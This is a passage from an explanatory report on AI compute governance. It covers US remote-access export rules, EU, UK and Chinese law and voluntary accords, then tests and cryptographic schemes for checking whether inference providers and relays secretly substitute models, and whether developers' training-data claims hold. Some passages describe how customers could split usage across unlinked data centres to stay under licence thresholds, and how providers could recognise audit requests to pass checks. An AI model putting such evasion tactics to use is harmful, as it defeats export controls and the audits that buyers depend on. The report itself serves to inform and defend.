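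Capacity is added up across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose the Norwegian operator rents 500 H100s, or 7.9 million units of TPP, to its Shanghai-owned customer. If a linked site in Sweden supplies the same customer with another 300, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence.

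A customer could stay below the threshold by using operators whose data centres are not linked. With 700 H100s from each of four operators, it would have 2,800 chips, but each operator would supply only 11.1 million units. FLOP counts have the same weakness when customers split their work among providers. It is less clear whether one operator must count unrelated Chinese customers together. The Bureau's introduction to the rule refers to supplying "an entity" in one sentence and "companies" in others. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on the threshold and on how sites are counted together.

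### Exemptions, deadlines and a remaining gap

The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses what online shops and social networks show their users. The Bureau considers them a lesser threat to national security. The rule therefore depends on what the customer computes as well as who the customer is. An operator that relies on the exemption must trust the customer's account of the work or find a way to check it. Detecting that a customer is training a model would not show whether the exemption applies, because companies train recommenders too.

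Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions. The rule also contains assertions about whether past arrangements of this kind were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable".

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because the US government sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly, are filed. Singapore's government responded that it was consulting affected companies and did not condone using ties to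 Singapore to get round other countries' laws (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026).

Businesses reacted within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused related loans.

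The rule covers exports and foreign data centres, but not chips that stay in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The 2024 proposal would have addressed a closely related case, in which a foreign customer rents computing power from a US cloud company. Under the present rules, a Norwegian operator may therefore have to investigate a customer more closely than an operator in Virginia would.

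### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on those who develop AI models and systems or use them professionally, and sets none specifically for companies that rent out chips. The Act calls the developer of a general-purpose model its "provider". These developers must keep technical documentation, including how much computation and time training took. They must also have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties if they meet the Act's conditions for free and open-source release.

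These duties can pass to a company that adapts another developer's model. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, the company generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Few companies that adapt a large model to a speciality such as clinical notes would use nearly that much.

For models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that trains on rented chips is therefore responsible for the security of data centers it does not own. The Act affects infrastructure providers indirectly, because the developer will need them to accept security obligations by contract.

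The Act is more explicit about suppliers to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. A company that supplies tools, services, components or processes for such a system must agree in writing with the system's developer on the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. "Services" might include plain computing power, but the preamble's examples, such as training and testing models, suggest that the rule is meant for suppliers more closely involved in development.

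This duty is not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

Cybersecurity law applies directly to infrastructure providers. The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, covers medium-sized and large cloud and data-centre companies. They must manage the risks to their systems, including those from their own suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. For the most important companies, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive protects all data on their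 machines alike, including a clinic's records and a developer's model weights, but it does not require providers to ask what their customers are computing.

Financial regulators go further because many banks depend on the same few cloud companies. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank's contract with a cloud company must include terms on where the data are, how the bank can get them back and, for important functions, the bank's right to inspect the supplier. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it themselves. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and the data-centre company Equinix. Supervisors can demand documents from these companies, inspect them and impose daily penalties if they refuse. Few other laws let a regulator examine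 the big infrastructure providers so directly. However, the act is meant to protect the stability of banks and insurers, and it gives no corresponding right to a hospital that uses the same data centre.

### The United Kingdom and China

British law has placed security duties on cloud companies since 2018. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations, all but the smallest must take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to their systems. They must also report any incident with a substantial impact to their regulator, the Information Commissioner, within 72 hours. The regulations originally left out companies that only rent out space and power in a data centre. As introduced in November 2025, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend similar duties to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or at least ten megawatts if they serve only their owner.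 Neither the regulations nor the bill requires cloud companies to check who owns their customers or to report large training runs.

China's identity rule is broader. Its Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires internet companies, along with hotels, banks and car-hire firms, to check their customers' identities and refuse service to anyone who will not cooperate. The rule has no computing threshold, so it covers even a customer renting one chip. The Cybersecurity Law adds security duties for "network operators", a term broad enough to include cloud companies. They must keep network logs for at least six months and give technical support to the police and state security agencies. These laws help the authorities identify who is using a service, but they do not set up a system for counting computation or identifying large training runs.

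### The White House Accord

In the United States, some of the companies at the bottom of the chain have also made voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

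The accord includes infrastructure providers as well as model developers, since Nvidia designs most of the chips that other companies rent out, and SpaceX and Google own large data centres. But Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest cloud businesses, are not among the six companies. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may begin work without an agreed list of what to examine. The reported commitments concern how companies control their own operations and include no duty to check customers.

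### Customer identity, security and data use

Few of these rules cover more than one of the three subjects, so a provider could know who owns a customer and still protect that customer's data badly. The rules on customer identity mostly come from export control or policing.

| Rule | Who must act | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule | Chip exporters and foreign data centres | Customer identity |
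| US licence conditions for chips sent to China | Companies receiving the chips | Customer identity |
| Chinese counter-terrorism and cybersecurity laws | Internet companies and network operators | Customer identity and security |
| EU AI Act | Mainly model developers | Model safety and security, information about training data |
| NIS2 and the UK regulations | Cloud companies and, under NIS2, data centres | Security |
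| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms and their technology suppliers | Security and continuity of service |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six AI, chip and infrastructure companies | Internal safety controls |

Rules on data use come mostly from privacy law, which applies to certain kinds of data whether or not AI is involved. HIPAA, for example, covers a US clinic's records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that handles personal data for a customer may use the data only on the customer's documented instructions. The company must also give the customer the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and must allow audits.

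## Can a buyer check which model an inference provider is running?

A buyer can often detect a crude model swap with a few hundred test requests costing less than a dollar. The tests are much weaker when the substitute closely resembles the advertised model or answers only some of the requests, and several of them also flag honest providers. The buyer also needs trustworthy answers from the genuine model for comparison. It can get them by running its own copy of an open-weight model, but for a closed model it has to query the owner's official service.

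### Why providers' answers differ

A provider can save money through model substitution, which means answering with a different model from the one advertised, or a degraded version of it. A smaller model needs less computing power for each answer, and a customer who sees only the text may not notice the difference on easy questions. If the clinic's inference provider ran a much smaller model than advertised, many of the notes would probably still read well. A provider can also keep the same model but store its weights less precisely, which is called quantisation. Weights stored as 8-bit numbers take half the memory of 16-bit ones, but the model loses some accuracy.

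Honest providers running the same model can also give different answers. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the provider's software picks one at random. The temperature setting controls how often it picks an unlikely token. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *API-TAIL* that providers usually choose such settings without documenting them. Many providers also add hidden instructions (a "system prompt") to the customer's request. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared expected and reported token counts at 75 endpoints on OpenRouter. An endpoint is the address at which a company offers one particular model. At 44 per cent of the endpoints, the input departed from the model's official format, in some cases because of hidden instructions. Software faults cause further differences, and even a perfect copy of a model can give different answers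 because chips do not always round long calculations the same way.

### Audits of the relay market

Relays can substitute models especially easily because many of their customers cannot use the official service and so have nothing to compare the answers with. *How to buy cheap Claude tokens* (Qian, 2026) describes relays that sell Chinese developers access to Anthropic's models for as little as a tenth of the official price. Anthropic does not offer these models in China. The operators keep their costs down by registering accounts in bulk, using up free credits and splitting one flat-rate subscription among many users. Willison (2026) reports that some also use stolen credit cards. A relay can save more money by sending a request for an expensive model to a cheaper one and relabelling the answer.

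Yage Zhang and colleagues published the first systematic audit of such relays, *Real Money, Fake Models*, in March 2026. The 17 services they identified appear in 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services. The researchers audited only three services in depth, between September and December 2025, and chose them partly for their popularity. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, 24 endpoints in all.

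The researchers put the same benchmark questions to the relays and the official services. The largest gap was on MedQA, which uses questions from US medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 per cent correctly through Google's own service but about 37 per cent through each of the three relays, a drop of up to 47 percentage points. On a test of legal reasoning, the same model scored 40 to 43 points lower through the relays. In competition mathematics, one relay's versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Reasoner scored 40 and 39 points lower than the official ones.

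Zhang and colleagues identified the models with LLMmap, a program that asks a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46 per cent), the answers matched a model other than the one advertised. The models two relays advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of the two relays charged OpenAI's full price.

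In trials on models of known identity, LLMmap missed 5 per cent of substitutes and wrongly rejected 3 per cent of genuine models. At that rate, if all 24 endpoints were genuine, fewer than one would fail by mistake on average, so test errors are unlikely to explain all 11 failures. Four of the failures are still hard to read as fraud, because the answers matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of the cheaper GPT-5-mini, which would not save money for the relay.

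The worst medical results came from endpoints that passed the identity test, where accuracy fell from 84 to 37 per cent. A buyer who checked only the model's identity would have missed this fall. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays ran the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash but switched off or shortened the reasoning it normally does before answering.

Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how much accuracy the buyer lost. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three services. Wu and colleagues' test of 20 relays flagged many more of the cheap ones, which suggests that price does matter.

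Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten commercial relays. They trained a classifier to recognise each model from features such as the number of reasoning steps and the correctness of the final answer. It classified 97 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5. At five of the nine relays that offered GPT-5, the share was between 89 and 97 per cent, but at the other four it was 71, 48, 35 and 13 per cent. Lin and colleagues treat the low shares as signs of possible substitution, since they could not see which models the relays used. They also found that one relay charged 63 per cent more for GPT-4o than its own published prices and token counts implied.

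Relays may also profit from the prompts and answers they handle, because records of programmers working with a strong model are useful training data. According to Qian, some Chinese developers have said publicly that relays earn their real margin by selling these logs, but systematic collection and sale "remains unverified". Later in the same article, Qian writes that users' data "demonstrably" reach such markets. The evidence is that collections of Claude's reasoning with no stated origin circulate online, but Qian traces none of them to a particular relay. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*, a news report on this research, nevertheless presents the resale as fact.

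### Checks by a model owner and a marketplace

Users may blame an open-weight model for a provider's mistakes, so the model's owner has reason to care how other companies run it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, released a set of tests called the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside its Kimi K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores and that wrong sampling settings caused many of them. Moonshot then compared outside providers with its own service and found widespread differences.

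The verifier first confirms that a provider enforces the required settings. It then runs five benchmarks, which cover text in images, other visual material, mathematics, the use of software tools, and programming. The mathematics problems require long answers, which expose memory faults and losses of precision that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot publishes its own scores for comparison, gives providers early access to new models so they can find faults before release, and plans a public ranking.

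These tests measure quality, so a different model that scored equally well would pass. A provider that knows when the tests will run can also use its best set-up while they run. Moonshot has an interest in the results too, because it sells access to Kimi in competition with the providers it ranks.

OpenRouter can compare providers on real traffic. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) describes how the company checks every tool call, which is a model's instruction to other software to do something, such as book an appointment. OpenRouter checks that the instruction is in a valid format, that the tool exists, and that the details fit what the tool accepts. It also records how often each provider's models call tools and how often customers block the provider. Its "exacto" option sends customers' requests only to providers that do well on all these measures. OpenRouter said it would suspend providers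 whose benchmark scores fell outside an acceptable range until they fixed the problem.

Clark does not believe that any of OpenRouter's providers has deliberately lowered quality. OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and within a week of the release its scores varied widely among providers. The scores had moved much closer together by September, as one would expect if providers were correcting faults. But OpenRouter depends on these providers for its business, and it planned to show them their benchmark results in private. Its checks also cover only the providers, so customers still have to trust OpenRouter itself.

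### Comparing many answers

A tester cannot simply look for identical answers, because a genuine model may answer the same question differently each time. Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2024, compares the whole spread of answers:

1. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the suspect endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model.
2. A program compares the answers character by character and calculates how much more alike answers from the same source are than answers from different sources.
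3. The program mixes all the answers, divides them at random into two groups and repeats the calculation many times, which shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.
4. The endpoint fails if the real difference is larger than 95 per cent of the random ones.

A genuine endpoint set up exactly like the trusted copy should therefore fail about one time in 20. In Zhang and colleagues' trials with known models, the method wrongly rejected 4.7 per cent of genuine endpoints and missed 18.7 per cent of substitutes. Wang and colleagues report that the method's inventors flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models.

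However, few providers use exactly the tester's set-up. Wang and colleagues took five open-weight models and changed only the hidden instructions, so any rejection was a mistake. The new instructions were a single blank space, one line telling the model to be helpful, or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected the model in 10 of 15 trials, three of which used the blank space. A rival test, which ranks each answer by its probability under the claimed model, did so in eight.

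### Comparing choices of tools

AgentProv, the test that Wang and colleagues propose, ignores the wording of answers and looks at which tool a model picks. Models that can choose among several equally suitable e-mail programs differ in which one they tend to use, and hidden instructions rarely change the choice. The tester prepares 20 situations of this kind and runs each one 50 times on the suspect endpoint and 50 times on a trusted copy, shuffling the order of the tools. The distance between the two is

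T = (1/K²) × Σ (r − s)²

where K is the number of situations, r is the share of runs in which the trusted copy picked a given tool, and s is the suspect's share for the same tool. The sum covers every tool in every situation.

Suppose that in one situation the trusted copy picks three tools in 80, 16 and 4 per cent of runs, and the suspect picks them in 30, 60 and 10 per cent. The squared differences are 0.25, 0.194 and 0.004, which add up to about 0.447. The tester adds up these sums for all 20 situations, divides by 400 and uses random shuffling, as in Model Equality Testing, to see whether chance could explain the result.

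The test distinguished all 630 possible pairs among 36 open-weight models and never rejected a model compared with itself. It wrongly flagged a genuine model in one of the 15 trials with hidden instructions. A full test takes 1,000 requests and costs well under a dollar. The test is much less sensitive to partial substitution. An endpoint passed when GPT-4o-mini answered half the requests and GPT-4o answered the rest.

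Of nine real endpoints at OpenRouter, AgentProv accepted seven and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Five of the endpoints showed signs of hidden instructions, which may explain much of the disagreement. But the providers did not disclose what they were running, so Wang and colleagues could not tell which verdicts were right.

### Why tests accuse honest providers

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, argue that these tests are all flawed because they compare an endpoint with the genuine model in one reference set-up, although a provider may legitimately use many. They ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B as a programming assistant in nine set-ups taken from its documentation and common practice. When they compared these honest services with the default set-up alone, their own measurements led to a false accusation in 68.6 per cent of audits. When they allowed any of the nine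 set-ups, the figure fell to 1.4 per cent. AgentProv also led to false accusations in some set-ups.

Collecting more evidence makes false accusations more common. The tests detect any difference between two sources, including a difference in temperature, and longer tests detect it more reliably. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average rate of false accusations from 24 to 37 per cent.

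Tolerating larger differences does not help either, because some legitimate changes, such as switching off the model's reasoning, altered its behaviour more than replacing it with a modified version did. CertClaim therefore treats the list of permitted set-ups as part of the provider's claim, and rejects the claim only if no single set-up on the list explains all the evidence.

It therefore matters who writes the list. Lu and colleagues count a service with reasoning switched off as honest, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that reduced reasoning caused the collapse in medical accuracy, so a clinic would want to prohibit it. The clinic's contract should specify the number precision, the reasoning mode and any added instructions as well as the model's name. Otherwise, even a perfect test could not show whether the provider had broken the contract.

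API-TAIL also allows for different set-ups. The tester collects 200 ordinary answers from the endpoint and runs the claimed model locally to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. A program then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which accounts for most of the effect of the provider's settings, and counts the answers that still look out of place. The endpoint fails if it has more of these than the genuine model produces in any of 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups.

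Mei and colleagues' test had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9 per cent at 26 endpoints they took to be honest. They also simulated providers that used a different model for a tenth of their answers, in 16 combinations of models and request types. The test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of these combinations. It did worst when Qwen3.6-27B replaced its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. With long answers from the developer's own platform, it detected that substitution at most 7 per cent of the time, even when the older model answered a quarter of the requests. The test also needs the model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it on a closed model.

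In an earlier and harsher assessment, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) called software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". They found that tests on text needed many requests and missed subtle substitutions. Tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens failed because those probabilities vary between honest runs. Newer tests need fewer requests, but the results for partial substitution and closely related models support the rest of the assessment. Cai and colleagues recommend hardware attestation instead.

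### How many answers should a buyer check?

Suppose a buyer could tell with certainty whether a single answer came from the right model. If the provider substitutes a share p of its answers, a random check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent checks catch at least one substitute is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 5 per cent and n = 60, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. The total number of requests hardly matters, so 60 checks work about as well for a clinic with 10,000 requests as for a hospital group with ten million.

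Real checks are imperfect, and most of the tests above assess a whole batch of answers at once. If a check detects a share d of the substituted answers, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − (1 − pd)^n. The table shows how many random checks give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The detection rates of 42 and 1.3 per cent are the lowest that *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports for a smaller substitute model and for a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, respectively.

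| Share of answers substituted | Perfect check | Check that recognises 42% | Check that recognises 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 70 | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 59 | 142 | about 4,600 |
| 1% | 299 | 712 | about 23,000 |

False alarms also accumulate. If a check wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine answers, 60 checks of an honest provider have a 45 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^60) of producing at least one false alarm. The buyer would then need several flagged answers before accusing the provider, which takes more checks.

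The formula also requires the checked answers to be a random sample of all the answers. They are not if the provider can recognise test requests and treats them differently, or if it substitutes only at certain times, for certain customers or on certain kinds of request, and the sample misses these. A buyer can reduce the risk by drawing the sample from its own ordinary requests, keeping the questions private and repeating the checks throughout the contract. For a buyer that finds substitution and wants to know its extent, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that estimates the share of requests a relay has diverted.

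### Proving a random sample of answers

Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE to make random checks harder to cheat by requiring the provider to prove how it produced the selected answers:

1. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a short code that keeps the weights secret but prevents the provider from later claiming to have used different ones.
2. For each request, the provider records the scores from which the model chose each token, and sends the customer a commitment to those scores with the answer.
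3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. Once it has an answer, it reveals its identity and demands a proof.
4. The provider recalculates the scores with the committed model at high precision, and proves how far they lie from the recorded ones. Honest rounding errors produce very few large gaps, whereas another model produces many.

The check detected a smaller substitute model in 42 to 99 per cent of individual answers, depending on the model and the questions, but detected the switch to 8-bit numbers in only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent. Guo and colleagues compensate for low detection rates by checking many answers. In their example, an auditor checks 3,000 answers a day and raises the alarm if at least four look wrong. If the provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests and the check detects 1 per cent of those, about three answers a day will look wrong on average. The auditor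 would raise the alarm on at least 30 per cent of days, so the provider's chance of going undetected for 30 days would be about 0.7^30, or less than 1 in 40,000.

If the check wrongly flags at most one genuine answer in 100,000, an honest provider would set off the alarm on fewer than one day in ten million. Guo and colleagues extrapolated the rate of wrong flags, because the check wrongly flagged none of the few thousand answers they tested.

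Keeping the records slows the service by 1 per cent or less. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original answer, which is practical only because the auditor asks for so few. The prototype produces its proofs inside a protected area of a processor, so the buyer has to trust that hardware. Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need for that trust but take much more computation to produce.

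The scheme is designed to catch providers that cheat to save money, and its calculations assume they cheat on at least a tenth of requests. It offers little protection against a provider that tampers with a few chosen answers. It also needs the provider's cooperation, which an anonymous relay is unlikely to give. The commitment ties the provider to one set of weights but doesn't show that they belong to the model the customer ordered. Outsiders can check an open-weight model against the published files, but they need the owner's help to check a closed one.

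## Can anyone verify how data are used?

A developer can prove mathematically that it trained a small model on particular data, but nobody can yet prove that a large company did not keep a customer's prompts or train on them. Buyers therefore rely mostly on contracts. The table shows what evidence exists for each of the three claims companies make about data.

| | "We trained only on these data" | "We do not keep your prompts" | "We do not train on your prompts" |
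|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | The model owner | Every company that can read the prompts | Every company with a copy of the prompts and chips to train on |
| Promise or contract | Yes, and some laws require a public summary | Yes | Yes |
| Audit or certificate | Only if the owner or a court opens the data to inspection | Yes, for procedures and settings | Yes, for procedures and settings |
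| Statistical testing | Weak | None | Can catch some breaches but not rule them out |
| Attestation | Research prototypes | For particular machines and programs | For particular machines and programs |
| Mathematical proof | For small models | None | None |

The first claim is harder to verify than it looks because of the word "only." Showing that a dataset was used to train a model is much easier than showing that no other data were used.

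### What developers disclose about training data

The model owner has the data, the code and the logs of the training run, so outsiders have to start with what it publishes. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to publish a summary of their training data. The official template covers public and private datasets, material copied from websites, users' data, and synthetic data generated by other models.

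Few developers had published the required summaries of training content by January 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four, all from smaller developers or open projects, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. It found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. More summaries may have appeared since, because the European Commission could not enforce the requirement until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

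Blankvoort and colleagues checked each document against up to 242 criteria, such as whether the developer had named a contact and described its sources clearly. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss open models, scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33 and 25 per cent and lacked the section on users' data, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary. The researchers read the documents but did not inspect the training data, so a well-written but false summary could score highly.

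California has a similar law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), Shen, Liu and colleagues argue that such laws often require the wrong information. A summary may show that a dataset contains personal information without telling a patient whether hers is included. She would need a service that checks a given text against the training data, and no current law requires one.

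Enforcement is also weak in California. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format. The state would probably have to use its unfair-competition law, whose penalties reach only $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may face a far more expensive lawsuit, so it has a reason to disclose little.

Shen and colleagues compare training-data summaries with food labels, which US regulators have struggled to police. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 per cent of sampled products had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content, yet it later gave up random sampling. Training-data summaries are even harder to check, because a laboratory can test food without the manufacturer's records, but nobody can reconstruct a full training set from a finished model.

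Companies that sell AI to public bodies often disclose little about training data, even when the customer asks. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson et al., 2026) examined 39 fact sheets that vendors had submitted to the GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies. Twenty-two received the lowest of three scores for training data, meaning they gave little or no relevant information. One vendor wrote only that its data were "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results.

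Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Vendors worried about legal risk and competitors, and many treated the sheets as marketing because the coalition publishes them in a searchable register. The coalition mainly checks that answers are complete, not that they are accurate. Some officials still found the sheets useful for starting a conversation, and a clinic might likewise learn more from follow-up questions than from the form.

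Outsiders can also test a model by asking it to continue a passage they suspect it was trained on. The results are hard to interpret because, as Shen and colleagues explain, a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and can reproduce word for word a passage that was not in its training data.

### Signed records made during training

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the data, models and software from which an AI system was built. Developers usually write these lists themselves, which makes them promises. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a training platform that compiles the list itself while it trains the model:

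1. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. It cannot upload its own training code.
2. The platform gives the job to a worker, an isolated program that downloads the files and runs a fixed training routine.
3. The worker records the settings, the software environment and the results.
4. It calculates a hash of every input and output file, including the trained model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
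5. It puts the hashes in a record of the job and signs this record with the platform's secret key. It then produces and signs the bill of materials, which refers to the record.
6. A buyer checks the signatures with the platform's public key, and compares the hash of any file it holds with the hash on the list.

Making the bill took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. This added 3 per cent to the shortest runs and less than 0.2 per cent to the longest. The tests used a single consumer graphics chip, an Nvidia RTX 3060.

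The prototype handles only classification (sorting items into categories) and regression (predicting numbers) on tables and images, so it could not adapt a language model to clinical notes. Vandendriessche and colleagues exclude custom code, which makes the prototype less flexible, because a developer could use it to falsify the record.

A valid signature shows which files went into the training run, but not where the data came from or whether anyone consented to their use. Deliberately corrupted data also pass the check if they are in the right format. The buyer has to trust the platform's operator, so the method is closer to an audit by someone who observes the whole run than to hardware attestation. Other prototypes, such as Atlas and Laminator, use protected hardware.

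The developer could also take the finished model elsewhere and train it further on other data. The new weights would have a different hash, but a customer who sees only the model's answers could not check the hash.

### Re-running parts of a training run

A verifier can also check a training run afterwards by repeating parts of it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, build on a 2023 proposal by Choi and colleagues called "proof of training data". It works roughly as follows:

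1. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. It also keeps the code and a log of the data used between checkpoints.
2. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. Starting from the earlier checkpoint in each pair, the verifier repeats the training with the declared code and data.
4. The verifier compares the result with the later checkpoint. The two should nearly match, allowing for small differences in how chips round numbers.
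5. Further tests look for signs that the developer forged the log.

A forged log can pass most random checks. For example, a developer could join the logs of two different training runs. If the combined log has 1,000 segments and only one false join, a verifier who repeats 20 segments at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Verifiers therefore also need tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

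Another defence is to choose the starting weights and data order at random, in a way the verifier can confirm. This stops the developer from arranging the data to steer the model towards a result chosen in advance. The verifier can also test for memorisation, which is strongest for recent training data. If a checkpoint shows no sign of having memorised the data listed just before it in the log, the log is suspect.

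A developer might also cheat by submitting a "training" program that merely copies finished weights hidden in the data file. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the code has the normal structure of a training program, but they warn that researchers have done only limited testing of the defences and that new attacks may work. Random ordering is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some forms of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

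Repeating 2 per cent of a run takes roughly 2 per cent of the original computation, which is still a lot for a frontier model. The verifier also needs secure machines, because the check exposes the developer's code, data and weights.

### How far mathematical proofs have got

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to show that running a certain program on a certain dataset produced a model's weights, while keeping the data and weights secret. The proof would show that this particular model was trained only on those data, because it would cover every step that changed the weights.

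*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) reviews proofs for each stage, from collecting raw data to answering users and removing data later. As of March 2025, nobody had built a system that covered the whole pipeline.

Proofs of training worked only for small models. A system called zkDL could prove one training update in under a second for a network with 10 million weights, but the largest language models have more than ten thousand times as many. At one second per update, proving 100,000 updates to the smaller network would take about 28 hours. Another system, VeriML, took 16.7 seconds to produce a proof for a small image classifier, while the computation itself took 1.5 seconds.

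Proving a single answer is easier than proving a training run, but was still slow. In one experiment, a proof for nanoGPT, a small language model, took 46 seconds to produce and less than 3 seconds to check. Whole audits with the ZKAudit system cost from $108 for a check on copyrighted material to $8,456 for a more complex audit.

Balan and colleagues identify two gaps between the stages. Developers filter, clean and convert raw data before training, and few systems can prove that this step was done correctly. Proofs of training and proofs of individual answers also tend to use incompatible methods. A user may therefore have good evidence that a developer trained some model on licensed data, but no evidence that this model wrote the answer they received. ZKAudit can link the two kinds of proof, so the second gap is not fundamental.

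The proofs also reveal the model's architecture, which many companies keep secret. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check the proofs in private and issue a certificate. The public would then have to trust the regulator, so the evidence would be closer to an audit than to a proof anyone can check.

### "We do not keep your prompts"

Any company that can read a prompt can copy it. In the clinic's case, the service provider, the relay and the inference provider can all read the prompt, so each would have to show that it kept nothing. Copying a prompt does not change the answer, so statistical tests cannot detect it.

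Contracts, including zero-retention promises from companies such as OpenAI, are the main evidence today of how data are used. An auditor can also check that logging is off, search backups and question staff, but the findings apply only to the systems and dates the audit covers. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies often treat general security certificates as a rough guide to a vendor's practices, but these certificates may not cover the deletion of prompts.

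Confidential computing could let a provider show that the program handling a prompt does not save it, but this would cover only the machines running that program. No method can search everywhere else a copy might be. Data take up little physical space, as Baker and colleagues point out. A year of the clinic's transcripts would fit on a memory stick.

### Deleting prompts or keeping them for checks

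Deleting prompts protects privacy, but it also destroys evidence. To confirm that a provider ran the model it advertised, or that it used its chips to answer customers as it claimed, a verifier might repeat a random sample of past requests. That requires the original prompts and answers. Baker and colleagues offer five compromises, which providers could combine:

- Customers with little data could simply confirm that their use was as declared, with no stored records.
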